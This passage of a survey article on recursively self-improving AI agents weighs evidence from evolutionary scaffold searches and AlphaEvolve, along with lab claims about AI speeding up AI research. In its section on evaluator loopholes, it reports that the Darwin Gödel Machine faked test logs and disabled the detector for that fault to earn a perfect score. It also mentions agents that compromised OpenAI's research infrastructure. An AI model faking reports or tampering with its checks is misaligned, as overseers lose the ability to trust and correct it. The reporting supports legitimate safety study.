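The scores of zero make the progress look larger than it was. The starting agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format. Since there are only two possible answers, fixing the format alone would raise the score to around 50%. One intermediate version accepted 99% of the papers and was right 49% of the time. The improvement in judgement is therefore closer to 20 points than 71.

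During the search, the agents wrote reward functions that taught a four-legged robot to walk forward. In the final test, they had to write rewards that maximized the height of the robot's body. The hand-adapted DGM often got stuck on the obvious reward, which teaches the robot to stand up straight. The hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump.

Hyperagents clearly beat the original DGM in both domains. Their lead over the version that people had adapted was not statistically significant, but they didn't need anyone to write new diagnosis instructions for each domain. When the researchers froze the meta agent at its starting version, the median score dropped to 0% on paper review and 0.213 on robotics, so editing the meta agent helped.

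### A test of whether improvement itself improved

A degree 4 claim requires evidence that a later improvement method works better than an earlier one from the same starting point. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment close to this. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and moved them to mathematics grading, which they had never encountered. They then froze the meta agent and gave it 50 rounds to build a good grader. To separate the two parts, they also moved only the task agent or only the meta agent:

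| Parts carried over | Median gain in accuracy | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0–0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0–0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54–0.63 |

The experiments in the first and third rows used the same model, starting task agent and number of rounds. They differed only in the procedure for making changes, and the evolved procedure did far better in every run. Meta agents from the hand-adapted DGM produced a median gain of 0 in the same test.

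The evolved meta agents had begun keeping records. One wrote a tool to track scores over time and a memory file for its conclusions. There it noted that version 55 of the paper reviewer was accurate but too harsh, and that version 66 had become far too lenient. It then planned to correct this with explicit grounds for rejecting papers. Such record-keeping is useful in any domain, which may explain why it transferred.

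Much of the gap could reflect basic competence, such as noticing and fixing a format error. The starting grader again scored zero because of its answer format, and the original meta agent had little guidance beyond its one-line instruction. The comparison also measured effort in rounds rather than computation, and an evolved meta agent could call the model more often in each round.

A longer experiment suggests that the head start matters less over time. After 200 rounds in which hyperagents could edit their meta agents, those that started afresh scored 61.0% on mathematics grading and those with earlier experience scored 64.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Progress in these experiments levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and the researchers write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

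In another experiment, the hyperagents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents. They started with random choice and soon rediscovered standard methods for balancing promising candidates against neglected ones. The average score across paper review and robotics was 0.428 with random parents, 0.491 with the rules the agents wrote, and 0.532 with the human-designed rule. None of these differences was statistically significant. This is the closest thing to a test of selection in self-editing agents, so the benefit of choosing parents by score remains unproven for them too.

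### Judging parents by their descendants

An agent's own score may be a poor guide to its value as a parent. It might solve many tasks with code that is hard to extend, while a weaker agent might produce better successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which a group including Schmidhuber developed, therefore judges an agent by the results of its family, meaning the agent and all its descendants. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the system adds up each family's successes and failures and draws a random number from a distribution centred near the family's success rate. The agent with the highest draw becomes the next parent. The distribution is wider for families with few results, so they still have a chance of being chosen.

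Suppose agent A solved 6 of its 10 tasks and its descendants solved 6 of 30, while agent B solved 4 of 10 and its descendants solved 22 of 30. Ranking by individual score would favour A. The Huxley-Gödel Machine will usually choose B, because B's family solved 26 of 40 in total and A's family solved 12 of 40.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine also chooses after each task whether to run another test or create a new agent, instead of putting every working child through a fixed block of tests as the DGM does. Promising agents therefore get more testing.

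### Learning from more than one failure

The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps this way of choosing parents but changes the evidence a parent gets before it edits itself. In the earlier systems, each change responds to one agent's attempt at one task. Liu and colleagues added two other kinds of evidence. The first is the agent's own attempts at two different tasks, so that it can tell a recurring weakness from a one-off failure. The second is an attempt at the same task by an agent from a different branch. The agent works out what the other did better and writes its own version instead of copying the code.

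In the comparison, both systems had the same model, starting agent and budget, which allowed 200 task evaluations and 24 new agents. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the score rose from 68.3% to 73.3% with the Huxley-Gödel Machine and to 78.3% with the Mendel version. On Polyglot, it rose from 50.8% to 77.9% with the Huxley-Gödel Machine and to 93.2% with the Mendel version.

The SWE-bench difference amounts to three tasks. The Polyglot lead is much larger, and Mendel also scored higher than Huxley on other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, which is harder, the Mendel agent evolved on Polyglot raised the score from 16.7% to 26.7%, while the Huxley agent lowered it to 13.3%. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs. In one test, a Mendel version without the cross-branch comparison reached 74.6% on Polyglot, slightly below the Huxley system it was meant to extend,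 which suggests that results can vary by several points between runs.

They also simulated the search, and the Mendel version performed better. This adds little independent support because the simulation assumed that the extra evidence makes each edit more likely to succeed. The advantage disappeared when they removed that assumption.

### Using the whole population

Group-Evolving Agents, an earlier system from 2026, lets a small group of parent agents share their task records and past changes. In published scores listed by Yan and colleagues, it scored 71.0% on SWE-bench with Claude 4.5 models, compared with 56.7% for the DGM with the same models. On Polyglot, it scored 88.3%, compared with 68.3% for the DGM.

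Sharing within a small group still leaves much of the archive unused. In one run of Group-Evolving Agents, the agents in the population had between them solved 9 more of the 60 tasks than the best single agent had. In October 2026, Yan and colleagues introduced population-centred evolution to narrow this gap. Before an agent changes its code, another model compares how the available agents handled a task. It reports how often each outcome occurred, suggests why some agents succeeded, and lists files to inspect. A diagnosis model then checks whether the explanation applies to the chosen parent.

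For example, 17 agents had attempted one SWE-bench task. Six solved it, ten submitted nothing, and one changed only the tests. From its own failure, a parent agent had concluded that it should check its work more carefully. Comparing all 17 attempts revealed a more basic fault in the agent, which could finish without checking whether it had produced any solution. The child agent added that check and a limited number of repair attempts.

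With the same models, starting agent and ten-generation schedule, the two methods compared as follows:

| | Starting agent | Group-Evolving Agents | Population-centred evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 200 tasks | 52.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| Polyglot, 225 tasks | 65.1% | 90.8% | 96.7% |
| Tokens used, SWE-bench | – | 2.98 billion | 1.92 billion |
| Tokens used, Polyglot | – | 0.99 billion | 0.41 billion |

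Yan and colleagues ran the search twice on SWE-bench and three times on Polyglot, counting the main run. In every run, population-centred evolution found an agent with a higher search score than any that Group-Evolving Agents found. This consistency is encouraging, though the number of runs is small. The search also did not use most of the tasks in the table.

Further tests showed that the benefit came from comparing the agents, not simply from giving the diagnosis model more records. When the model received a separate summary of every agent's attempt, the best search scores on Polyglot were 90.0–93.3%, about the same as with a closer analysis of the parents alone. When it received the combined counts, the observed pattern or both, the best scores were 98.3–100%.

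All seven other models that the researchers put into the evolved Polyglot agent scored higher on the 60 search tasks, by an average of 25.7 points. But a perfect score on those tasks appeared as early as generation 2, and the winning agent averaged 96.0% over five retests. These scores leave too little room on Polyglot to tell whether a longer run would have produced further improvement. The early peak also looks more like the result of fixing a few serious faults than the start of sustained improvement.

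### How much of the loop has closed?

Degree 3 self-improvement is now well supported. Several systems have improved the scaffold around a frozen model, and some of the gains carry over to new tasks and other models. The evidence is weakest on computation, because a better scaffold may also call the model more often, and the extra calls could account for some of the gain.

People invented the improvements to the evolutionary procedure between the DGM and population-centred evolution, namely the family-based choice of parents, the cross-branch comparisons and the population summaries. The agents then evolved within the improved procedure. The experiments with the Mendel Gödel Machine and population-centred evolution also lack a version in which the starting agent makes every change, so we can't tell from them how much the agents' growing skill contributed to later rounds.

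Hyperagents go further and provide the best evidence here for one part of degree 4. Their procedure for making improvements became better, and it stayed better when applied to a new domain. There is no evidence here of a series of such gains, in which each improved procedure produces a still better one, or of any improvement to the model itself.

Ren and colleagues distinguish updates to the scaffold, which are usually quick to make and easy to undo, from updates to the model, which are slower but more lasting. All the systems in this line of work update only the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future DGM could rewrite its own training script, but they left this out because training a model takes so much computation. Testing one scaffold on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost them about $350. To test a new training script, the system would first have to train a model with it.

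## What happens when the score stops measuring real improvement?

An evolutionary search selects for whatever raises an agent's score, which may be skill, luck or a loophole in the evaluator. If a parent was selected because it got lucky, the search wastes effort on an agent that was no better than the rest, since its children don't inherit the luck. An agent that exploits a loophole passes the exploit on to its children, and it keeps raising their scores.

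### Selecting for luck

Picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates the gain, as the scaffold searches on competition mathematics showed. If 50 equally good agents each have a 50% chance of solving any of 100 tasks, their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The top-scoring agent will get about 61%, but its expected score on new tasks is still 50%.

Real agents also differ in ability. Suppose their true success rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 2 points. The share of the winner's lead that reflects ability is then the variance in ability divided by the total variance. With 100 tasks, that is 2² / (2² + 5²), or about 14%:

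| Tasks per agent | Best score among 50 agents | Expected true success rate of that agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62.1% | 51.7% |
| 400 | 57.2% | 52.8% |
| 1,600 | 55.3% | 53.8% |

Testing agents on more tasks lowers the winning score but finds a better agent. It is also expensive, since testing one agent on 1,600 tasks would cost more than $9,000 at the Darwin Gödel Machine's rate of about $350 for 60 SWE-bench tasks.

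Search designers save most of their testing for promising agents. In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), agents must score 40% to get the longest test, a threshold Zhang and colleagues set after seeing how noisy the scores were in early runs. For an agent with a true success rate of 40%, the standard deviation of the measured score is 6.3 percentage points on 60 tasks and 3.5 on 200.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the raw success rate with a cautious estimate when picking the final agent. The estimate is the value that the true rate exceeds with 95% probability, given the agent's record. An agent that solved 4 of 5 tasks gets 42%, and one that solved 75 of 100 gets 67%, so the second ranks higher despite its lower raw score. This reduces the risk of picking an agent based on too little evidence, but the highest of many cautious estimates can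 still be partly due to luck.

### Raising the score without fixing the fault

The DGM sometimes falsely reported running tests. It wrote a log showing that the tests had passed, and because the log became part of its working record, it later treated the code as tested. Sakana AI describes how the researchers tried to have the DGM fix this fault. They scored how often the agent falsely reported using a tool, and asked the DGM to improve its score.

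In many cases the DGM proposed real solutions. In others, it disabled detection of the fault, despite explicit instructions not to. One version still had the fault but received a perfect score, so it would have ranked first on score alone. The researchers caught this by reading the code changes, which the DGM's archive stores for every agent.

AlphaEvolve cannot edit its evaluator, which prevents the most obvious form of cheating. In the DGM experiment, the agent could interfere with its evaluation because its own code could remove the markers that the detector depended on. Even a fully separate evaluator can miss flaws, as with the evolved contest programs that did well on public tests and badly on private ones.

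Human review worked here because the change was easy to recognise. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce code too complex for people to follow, and that the loop could amplify unwanted behaviour over generations if the benchmark doesn't measure properties such as safety. They suggest exploring designs with a component that the agent cannot modify and that can halt the rest of the system.

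### When every candidate passes

An evaluator that scores agents correctly can still stop being useful when they solve almost every task. If one agent fails 2% of tasks and another fails 1%, the better agent will score higher on a 60-task benchmark only about half the time. The two will tie in about 31% of comparisons, and the worse agent will score higher in the rest. If every agent solves every task, the search cannot use the score to choose between them.

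Iacob and colleagues saw a score stop measuring improvement in an experiment on writing scientific papers. An AI reviewer with fixed instructions judged an evolving AI writer, and by the end the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the validation set. Human reviewers had accepted half of the papers in the dataset behind the experiment. The writer might have kept improving, but its acceptance rate could no longer rise to show it.

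A score also stops measuring improvement when the evaluator is very strict. A reviewer prompt from Sakana AI accepted only 1% of the papers by one evolved writer, so the score didn't show which of the rejected papers were better.

### Evolving the evaluator too

The Red Queen Gödel Machine, introduced in June 2026, makes the evaluator evolve as well. Its name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. For paper writing, it works as follows:

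1. Each entry in the archive contains a writer, a reviewer and a meta agent that can edit all three. People fix the surrounding code that runs the search and records the scores.
2. The search freezes one reviewer, which judges every writer until the next checkpoint. This keeps the writers' scores comparable.
3. Meanwhile, the search tests new reviewers on an anchor, a fixed set of papers that human reviewers have accepted or rejected.
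4. At the checkpoint, a new reviewer takes over only if its cautious estimate of accuracy on the anchor is higher than the current reviewer's.
5. The search deletes the scores that the old reviewer gave and judges those writers again when it returns to them.

Step 5 matters because the old scores would otherwise keep favouring what the old reviewer preferred. Each checkpoint comes after roughly twice as many evaluations as the one before, so the repeated scoring totals at most about twice the original number of evaluations.

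The evolved writers had higher acceptance rates than a writer from a similar search with a fixed evaluator. Four AI reviewers each judged 100 papers per writer:

| Reviewer | Fixed-evaluator writer | Red Queen writer, similar search cost | Best Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI prompt | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Published hyperagent | 12% | 43% | 40% |
| From the fixed-evaluator search | 64% | 81% | 86% |
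| From the Red Queen search | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 38.8% | 40.5% |

The averages are 1.78 and 1.86 times as high as the baseline, although finding the best writer took about five times as much search. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen search itself. Without that reviewer, the ratios fall to about 1.64 and 1.70, so most of the advantage remains. But individual reviewers accepted anywhere from 5% to 86% of the same writer's papers, and no human experts read them. The writers became better at satisfying several AI reviewers, but the result doesn't show whether they wrote better science.

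Including the system's own evaluator made more difference for mathematical proofs. The best evolved prover scored 4.33 points out of 7 from a panel of three AI graders, one of which had evolved alongside it, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by people. Without that grader, the evolved prover scored 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08.

The evidence for the graders is firmer because people had already marked the proofs used to test them. The evolved grader was 9% more accurate than those from earlier self-improving systems. It is less clear that replacing the evaluator caused the gain. In a further test with a smaller model, the full system matched the human grade on 67.3% of 548 proofs. A control in which provers and graders evolved together under a fixed evaluator reached 65.7%, and the full system with replacement switched off reached 56.0%. The uncertainty ranges were about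 20 points wide.

In programming, where ordinary tests already provided a score, adding an evolving code reviewer raised the success rate on unseen Polyglot tasks from 69.9% to 71.7%. That is three more tasks out of 166, but the search used 26–42% fewer tokens because asking a reviewer once takes fewer tokens than letting an agent attempt a task. In the University of Cambridge's announcement, *The Red Queen hypothesis*, the team calls the work preliminary and plans longer searches.

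### Searching without a score

Two later systems avoid overfitting to a benchmark by searching without benchmark scores. *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) gives an agent detailed records of earlier attempts to edit agents, including the reasoning, the tools used, the errors and the resulting code. The agent looks for a weakness and edits a copy of itself, which then performs the next round. In one run, the agent had trouble reading records because the display cut them off, so it built a text-search tool. A later version used the tool to find related code in a real programming task.

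The researchers ran two lines of agents for ten rounds with each of two model families and tested the final agents on three benchmarks. The two agents' average score was higher than the starting agent's in all six combinations of model family and benchmark. The largest gain was on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where one agent rose from 43.8% to 55.1%. The other agent from that search reached 44.9%, and one of the DeepSeek agents scored lower than its starting agent on a multilingual benchmark.

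SelfSearch was competitive with two score-guided searches and cheaper than both, at $4.03 against $7.90 and $8.59 with the DeepSeek models. But those searches had only ten tasks to guide them, so the comparison is noisy. With DeepSeek, full SelfSearch averaged 86.7% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 83.8% when the starting agent made every edit. This is consistent with agents becoming better editors, but the gap is only three or four tasks out of 120, and each version had one search per model family. Yang and colleagues say that further work should test how consistent the gains are across independent searches.

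People still supplied the goal. They told one line of agents to look for missing abilities and the other to get better at changing a failing plan, and they refined these instructions across pilot searches by reading what the agents did. They also chose a fixed number of rounds and a fixed program to run the model and enforce its limits.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, November 2026) presented a method called ELITE that combines changes instead of selecting the best one. In each round, a model reads the agent's code and proposes seven improvements. The agent builds each one separately from the same starting version. It then compares the seven programs, works out which changes are compatible and writes a new version that includes them. In one round, one program reported whether a command had failed, another could read very long output,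 and the combined version did both.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the same starting agent throughout. The two older systems used scores on 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide the search. The results are averages over three runs:

| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
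| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The score-guided systems gained more than 26 points on the tasks they searched with and almost nothing elsewhere, which suggests overfitting. But ELITE also gained far more on SWE-bench Pro than on the other benchmarks, though it never received a score from any of them. The starting agent must therefore have had more correctable faults on those tasks, so overfitting can't explain the whole difference. The stronger evidence of overfitting is that three methods with similar gains on SWE-bench Pro differed widely on the other two benchmarks.

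ELITE doesn't use task scores, but it still relies on human-written checks that the code compiles, the tools load, the agent has edited only permitted files, and the agent's main steps run in the right order. Without these checks, the average across the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. People also wrote the prompts that define a useful improvement and give the model instructions for combining changes.

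The checks cannot detect when a working agent has become worse. In one run, two of the five accepted updates lowered the score on SWE-bench Pro. The researchers discovered this only by testing the agents afterwards. Most of the gain came early, as with population-centred evolution. The first accepted update raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the remaining rounds added five points.

In both systems, the language model's judgement replaces the score. The model has learned from human code what a good tool looks like, and several of SelfSearch's inventions, such as viewing part of a file, resemble designs already known to help coding agents. This judgement may be enough to fix a crude scaffold, but it is less likely to work for changes whose value nobody can predict from reading the code. The model's weights also stay frozen, so its judgement can improve only as far as better tools and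 instructions allow.

### Can an evaluator improve without an outside anchor?

An anchor supplies answers that don't depend on the evaluator's judgment. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, it also limits how far the evaluator can improve. If every new reviewer must judge at least one more anchor paper correctly than the reviewer it replaces, a set of 100 papers allows at most 100 replacements. A reviewer that agreed with all 100 human decisions would have nothing more to learn from them, even if some were wrong.

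An anchor can also fail to reveal a fault. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search agreed with human decisions on 88% of unseen papers, compared with 80–84% for the Red Queen reviewers. Yet it accepted AI-written papers at up to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. The anchor contained only human-written papers, so accuracy on it couldn't reveal this. Iacob and colleagues changed the objective to reward later reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer was equally strict with both kinds, but the change assumed that the AI-written papers accepted earlier deserved rejection, and nobody had checked them individually.

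Without an anchor, such a bias could persist or grow. A reviewer that favours AI-written text might approve a successor with the same preference because their verdicts would agree. An evaluator could still make itself more consistent, for example by detecting when it gives the same paper different verdicts, but it might then be consistently wrong.

A proof checker or a set of software tests can serve as the anchor instead of human opinion. The checker can assess any number of new proofs, and the tests can show whether a program produces the required output. Zhang and colleagues suggest evolving the tasks along with the agents, which could keep a benchmark from becoming too easy. But each new task would need a reliable way to check the answer, and a proof checker can't measure whether a theorem is worth proving.

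A direct test would let evaluators choose their successors by their own judgement for several rounds, then compare the first and last evaluators on human decisions that none of the evaluators had seen. None of these three projects reports such a test. The Red Queen Gödel Machine always used an anchor to choose evaluators, and SelfSearch and ELITE had no separate evaluator to improve.

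## Has evolutionary search sped up AI development?

Running time is a good score for evolutionary search because a computer can measure it precisely and check that the program still gives the right answers. Google has used AlphaEvolve this way on the software and chips that train its models. The results are the best evidence that evolutionary search has achieved degree 2 self-improvement, in which AI improves the tools for building AI.

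### What Google reports

Novikov and colleagues announced the first results in May 2025, and Google added more in May 2026:

| What AlphaEvolve worked on | Reported effect | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication kernel for Gemini | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% | 2025 |
| Job scheduling in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average | 2025 |
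| FlashAttention, a GPU kernel for Transformers | Up to 32.5% faster | 2025 |
| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU | Fewer bits, same results; accepted for an upcoming chip | 2025 |
| Cache replacement policies | Found in two days, where people had needed months | 2026 |
| Spanner, a Google database | 20% less surplus writing to storage | 2026 |
| A large Transformer at Klarna | Training twice as fast, with better model quality | 2026 |

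A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are the chips Google designs for AI. A cache replacement policy determines which data a computer drops from its fast memory when that memory is full.

Google reported all the figures itself, including the one for Klarna, a payments company. It doesn't give the original training speed of Klarna's model, so the doubling may be due as much to slow original code as to a good search. The scheduling and circuit results are better supported. The scheduling rule had run in production for over a year when Google announced it, and TPU designers checked the circuit for correctness, as VentureBeat reported. By May 2026, according to Novikov and colleagues, Google was using AlphaEvolve regularly in TPU design.

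Novikov and colleagues point out that AlphaEvolve sped up the training of Gemini, the model it depends on to write candidate programs. Google has not reported whether the faster training made AlphaEvolve better at finding further improvements.

Google has published a fuller account of similar work on encryption software. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* describes a search, run on 100 TPUs, for faster ways to compute on encrypted data. The search started from code that experts had already optimised. Within 24 hours it cut the time for one central operation from 10 to 4 milliseconds, and it made two others 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast. The largest gain came from removing an unnecessary conversion between number formats.

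People still did much of the work. They wrote prompts that included a pool of possible optimisations, built the correctness and security tests, and reviewed the best program before merging it. Automating that review would require a reliable way to show that the old and new programs do the same thing, which the researchers call an unsolved problem.

### What a 1% saving amounts to

The 23% kernel speedup and the 1% saving in training time imply that the kernel took up about 5% of training time. If the kernel's running time fell by 23%, as Novikov put it to VentureBeat, its share was 1/23, or 4.3%. If it instead ran 1.23 times as fast, its running time fell by 18.7%, and its share was 5.3%. Even eliminating the kernel's running time would therefore have saved only about 5% of training time, a limit known as Amdahl's law.

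Small savings in training time compound slowly. After ten successive savings of 1%, training still takes 90.4% of the original time (0.99¹⁰), and halving the original time would take 69 such savings.

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year on average. At that pace, training time falls by another 1% roughly every four days. The comparison is loose, since GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and gains on small models may not carry over to large ones. But it suggests that the kernel contributed very little to overall progress, even if 1% of Gemini's training bill is a lot of money.

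Saving engineers' time could matter more. Google says that optimising a kernel used to take weeks of expert effort and now takes days of automated experiments. Experts who no longer tune kernels can work on something else, so a company can do more research. Google has not published how many kernels it optimises this way or how much engineers' time the work used to take.

### When would gains accelerate?

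Suppose that progress follows a formula economists use for research in general:

dA/dt = k × S^a × A^(1−b)

A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, S is research effort, and k is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps, and b measures how much harder improvements become to find as A rises. Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = k × S^a × A^(−b)

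If better algorithms make AI researchers more productive, S grows along with A. In the simplest case, S is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(a−b), so it rises with A only if a is greater than b.

With invented values of a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, doubling A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.3, or 1.23. If the two values are swapped, the same doubling multiplies it by 0.81. If a and b are equal, the growth rate stays constant.

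Assuming that S is proportional to A is generous, because it implies that 1% better algorithms produce 1% more research effort. If they produce only 0.5% more, the condition becomes a/2 > b, which the first example (a = 0.8, b = 0.5) fails. The condition is equivalent to a total elasticity above 1 in Cunningham's model, where the total combines the direct effect, 1 − b, with the effect through research effort.

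The evidence is reasonably clear that b is above 0 in traditional industries, and Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies that found the same for software and AI algorithms. The value of a for AI systems doing AI research is much less certain. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research productivity rises 9% per point of capability, which is the closest thing to a test of the whole condition. The condition requires 15%, so by that estimate the feedback is about 60% as strong as needed.

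The 9% is calculated from AI engineers' reports of their own productivity, which are weak evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed the case in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it objected to the size and framing of a staff survey and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Cunningham and colleagues have asked AI companies to publish better data, including how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

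### What slows the loop down

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) expresses the condition as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. The number compares the research productivity that a gain in capability adds with the productivity lost because the next gain is harder to find. For the formula above, with S proportional to A, it equals a/b. If it is above 1, the effects of a gain grow from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, they fade.

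The length of the development cycle limits how fast these gains can grow. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and each new generation of AI takes six months, an initial gain can grow by a factor of at most 1.5 per cycle, or 2.25 a year. More researchers or chips can bring growth closer to this limit, but they can't push it higher unless they shorten the cycle.

Burtsev also shows that progress can be rapid with a reproduction number below 1, since extra money and computing power speed up research directly. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier pace is therefore not evidence of a self-amplifying loop. Such a loop is still possible when every company's own number is below 1, because companies learn from each other. For example, if two companies each retain 0.7 of a gain through their own research and pass on 0.4 to the other, their combined number is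 1.1.

Chips have one of the longest improvement cycles. A faster kernel can be used as soon as engineers approve it, but a better circuit can't be used until designers finish a new chip and a factory makes it. In May 2025, AlphaEvolve's circuit was planned for an upcoming TPU, and in May 2026 Google described an AlphaEvolve circuit as part of its next generation of TPUs. If these are the same circuit, a year passed before it was close to being used to train models.

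Experiments need computing power too, so a company with more ideas than it can test gains little from more. Checking is also a limit, and at Anthropic, AI now produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. Removing the reviewers would be risky. METR estimated in a March 2026 *Notes* entry that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests on SWE-bench Verified.

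People can also decide to slow down. In July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August, it restricted experiments with its Astra models because of their hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power used for those experiments fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

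### What laboratories call recursive self-improvement

In 2026, the leading laboratories described speeding up AI development with language-model agents that write code, run experiments and fix faults, mostly without an evolutionary algorithm. Disagreement over how far this has gone comes partly from different definitions of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's definition requires full autonomy. In a June statement that gentic.news reproduced, OpenAI reported "early signs" of recursive self-improvement but defined it as AI development "accelerated by AI", a definition that AlphaEvolve's 1% saving already meets.

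OpenAI had made a similar claim in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it said had helped to engineer itself. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) discusses the release. In September, OpenAI reported that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

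OpenAI's figures show a large change in how its researchers work. By mid-August, agents put in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at customer prices. Experiments per researcher were at a record high, although available computing power had also grown. But people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities.

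Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code rather than their value. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. That is a large effect, but doubling each researcher's output doesn't necessarily double the speed at which a company improves its models.

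Anthropic also tested whether Claude could choose the next step in a research project. It asked several models what they would have done at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. Another Claude model, which knew how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But when Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Claude can often spot a researcher's mistake, but these results don't show that it could replace the researcher.

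Sceptics focus on this gap in judgement. In the Der Spiegel article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), the computer scientist Zitong Yang says that people still decide which part of the code AI should improve, and that AI is not good enough at checking its own results. Yang wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI and was about to join OpenAI at the time.

Salvaggio describes a more direct test, a study from summer 2026. Researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could build the software for the experiments but did the research itself badly. They made poor use of feedback and kept following approaches that had clearly failed. These are weaknesses of the models tested, which later models may not share. Anthropic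 considers it unclear whether today's training methods can produce good research judgement, but suggests that AI might eventually acquire it, as it has other skills it once lacked. By contrast, Salvaggio quotes a November prediction by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months.

Other critics quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, pointed to shortages of data and computing power or thought Anthropic's essay was partly marketing. Anthropic did have a commercial interest, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public (Fortune, 2026). But in the same essay, it also argued for being able to slow or pause AI development, which is unlikely to attract investors. The more serious problem is that outsiders can't check most of the internal figures.

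### Companies that bet on open-ended search

Two companies have made evolution central to their plans. One is Recursive Superintelligence, which had fewer than 30 staff when it announced $650 million in funding in May 2026. Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026) quotes a company statement that the fastest path to superintelligence is AI that improves itself through "open-ended algorithms". Such algorithms keep generating new problems to solve after solving the first one. The company cites natural evolution as its inspiration because each evolutionary innovation builds on earlier ones.

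The system in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, which the company published in June, runs many lines of research at once and combines promising branches. It also checks apparent gains for luck and cheating before accepting them. The company tested it on improving training algorithms, speeding up training and using hardware more efficiently. Gains in all three areas could count as degree 2 self-improvement if they carry over to training large models. But the company picked benchmarks with clear scores and little random variation, so success on them is little evidence that the system can choose research questions, the task at which the agents in the NeurIPS study failed.

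Jeff Clune, a co-founder who also worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, told Der Spiegel that the chance of self-improving AI was about 10% within two years and 50% within five. He has a stake in the outcome, and even his personal estimates imply that self-improving AI is unlikely in the near term.

The other company, Sakana AI, argues in its June announcement, *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, that evolutionary search can make self-improvement possible with modest computing power. Two of its examples are improvements to AI training itself. In 2024, a language model in an evolutionary loop wrote DiscoPOP, a method for training models on people's preferences. In 2025, ShinkaEvolve found a new way to spread work evenly across the parts of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each word. Sakana AI gives no figure for how much either method shortened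 the development of a later model.

ShinkaEvolve reportedly solved hard problems with only 150 samples, but simple repeated sampling did about as well when Gideoni and colleagues gave it the same budget. The Decoder objects more broadly that there is no proof that self-improving systems can make up for the advantage of very large data centres.

Variety might still matter because, according to Salvaggio, many copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas, so a closed loop could end up repeating itself. Archives and separate populations are meant to prevent this, and removing the archive from the Darwin Gödel Machine worsened its results. But a laboratory could also get variety by using several models or giving its agents different instructions, so the argument supports variety more than it supports evolutionary search.

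### How much of this is evolution?

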